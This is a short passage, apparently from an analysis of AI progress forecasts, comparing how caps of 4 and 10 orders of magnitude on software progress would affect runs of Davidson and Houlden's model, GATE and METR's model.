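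AI help makes both caps more relevant. In the median run by Davidson and Houlden, software gains 4.4 OOM in the first year alone, which a 4 OOM cap would rule out. A cap of 10 OOM is close to their median of 11. It would slow progress from early on, because r falls with every doubling, but software would not reach it within ten years. (Their cap and *GATE*'s measure different things, so equal numbers may not mean equal limits.)

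Even if a run reaches a cap on software progress, it may do so too late to change the forecast. Adding a cap of 4 orders of magnitude to the midpoint run of METR's model would end software progress around the middle of 2033. By then, AI in that run can already do 99% of AI research, so the headline date would stay the same.
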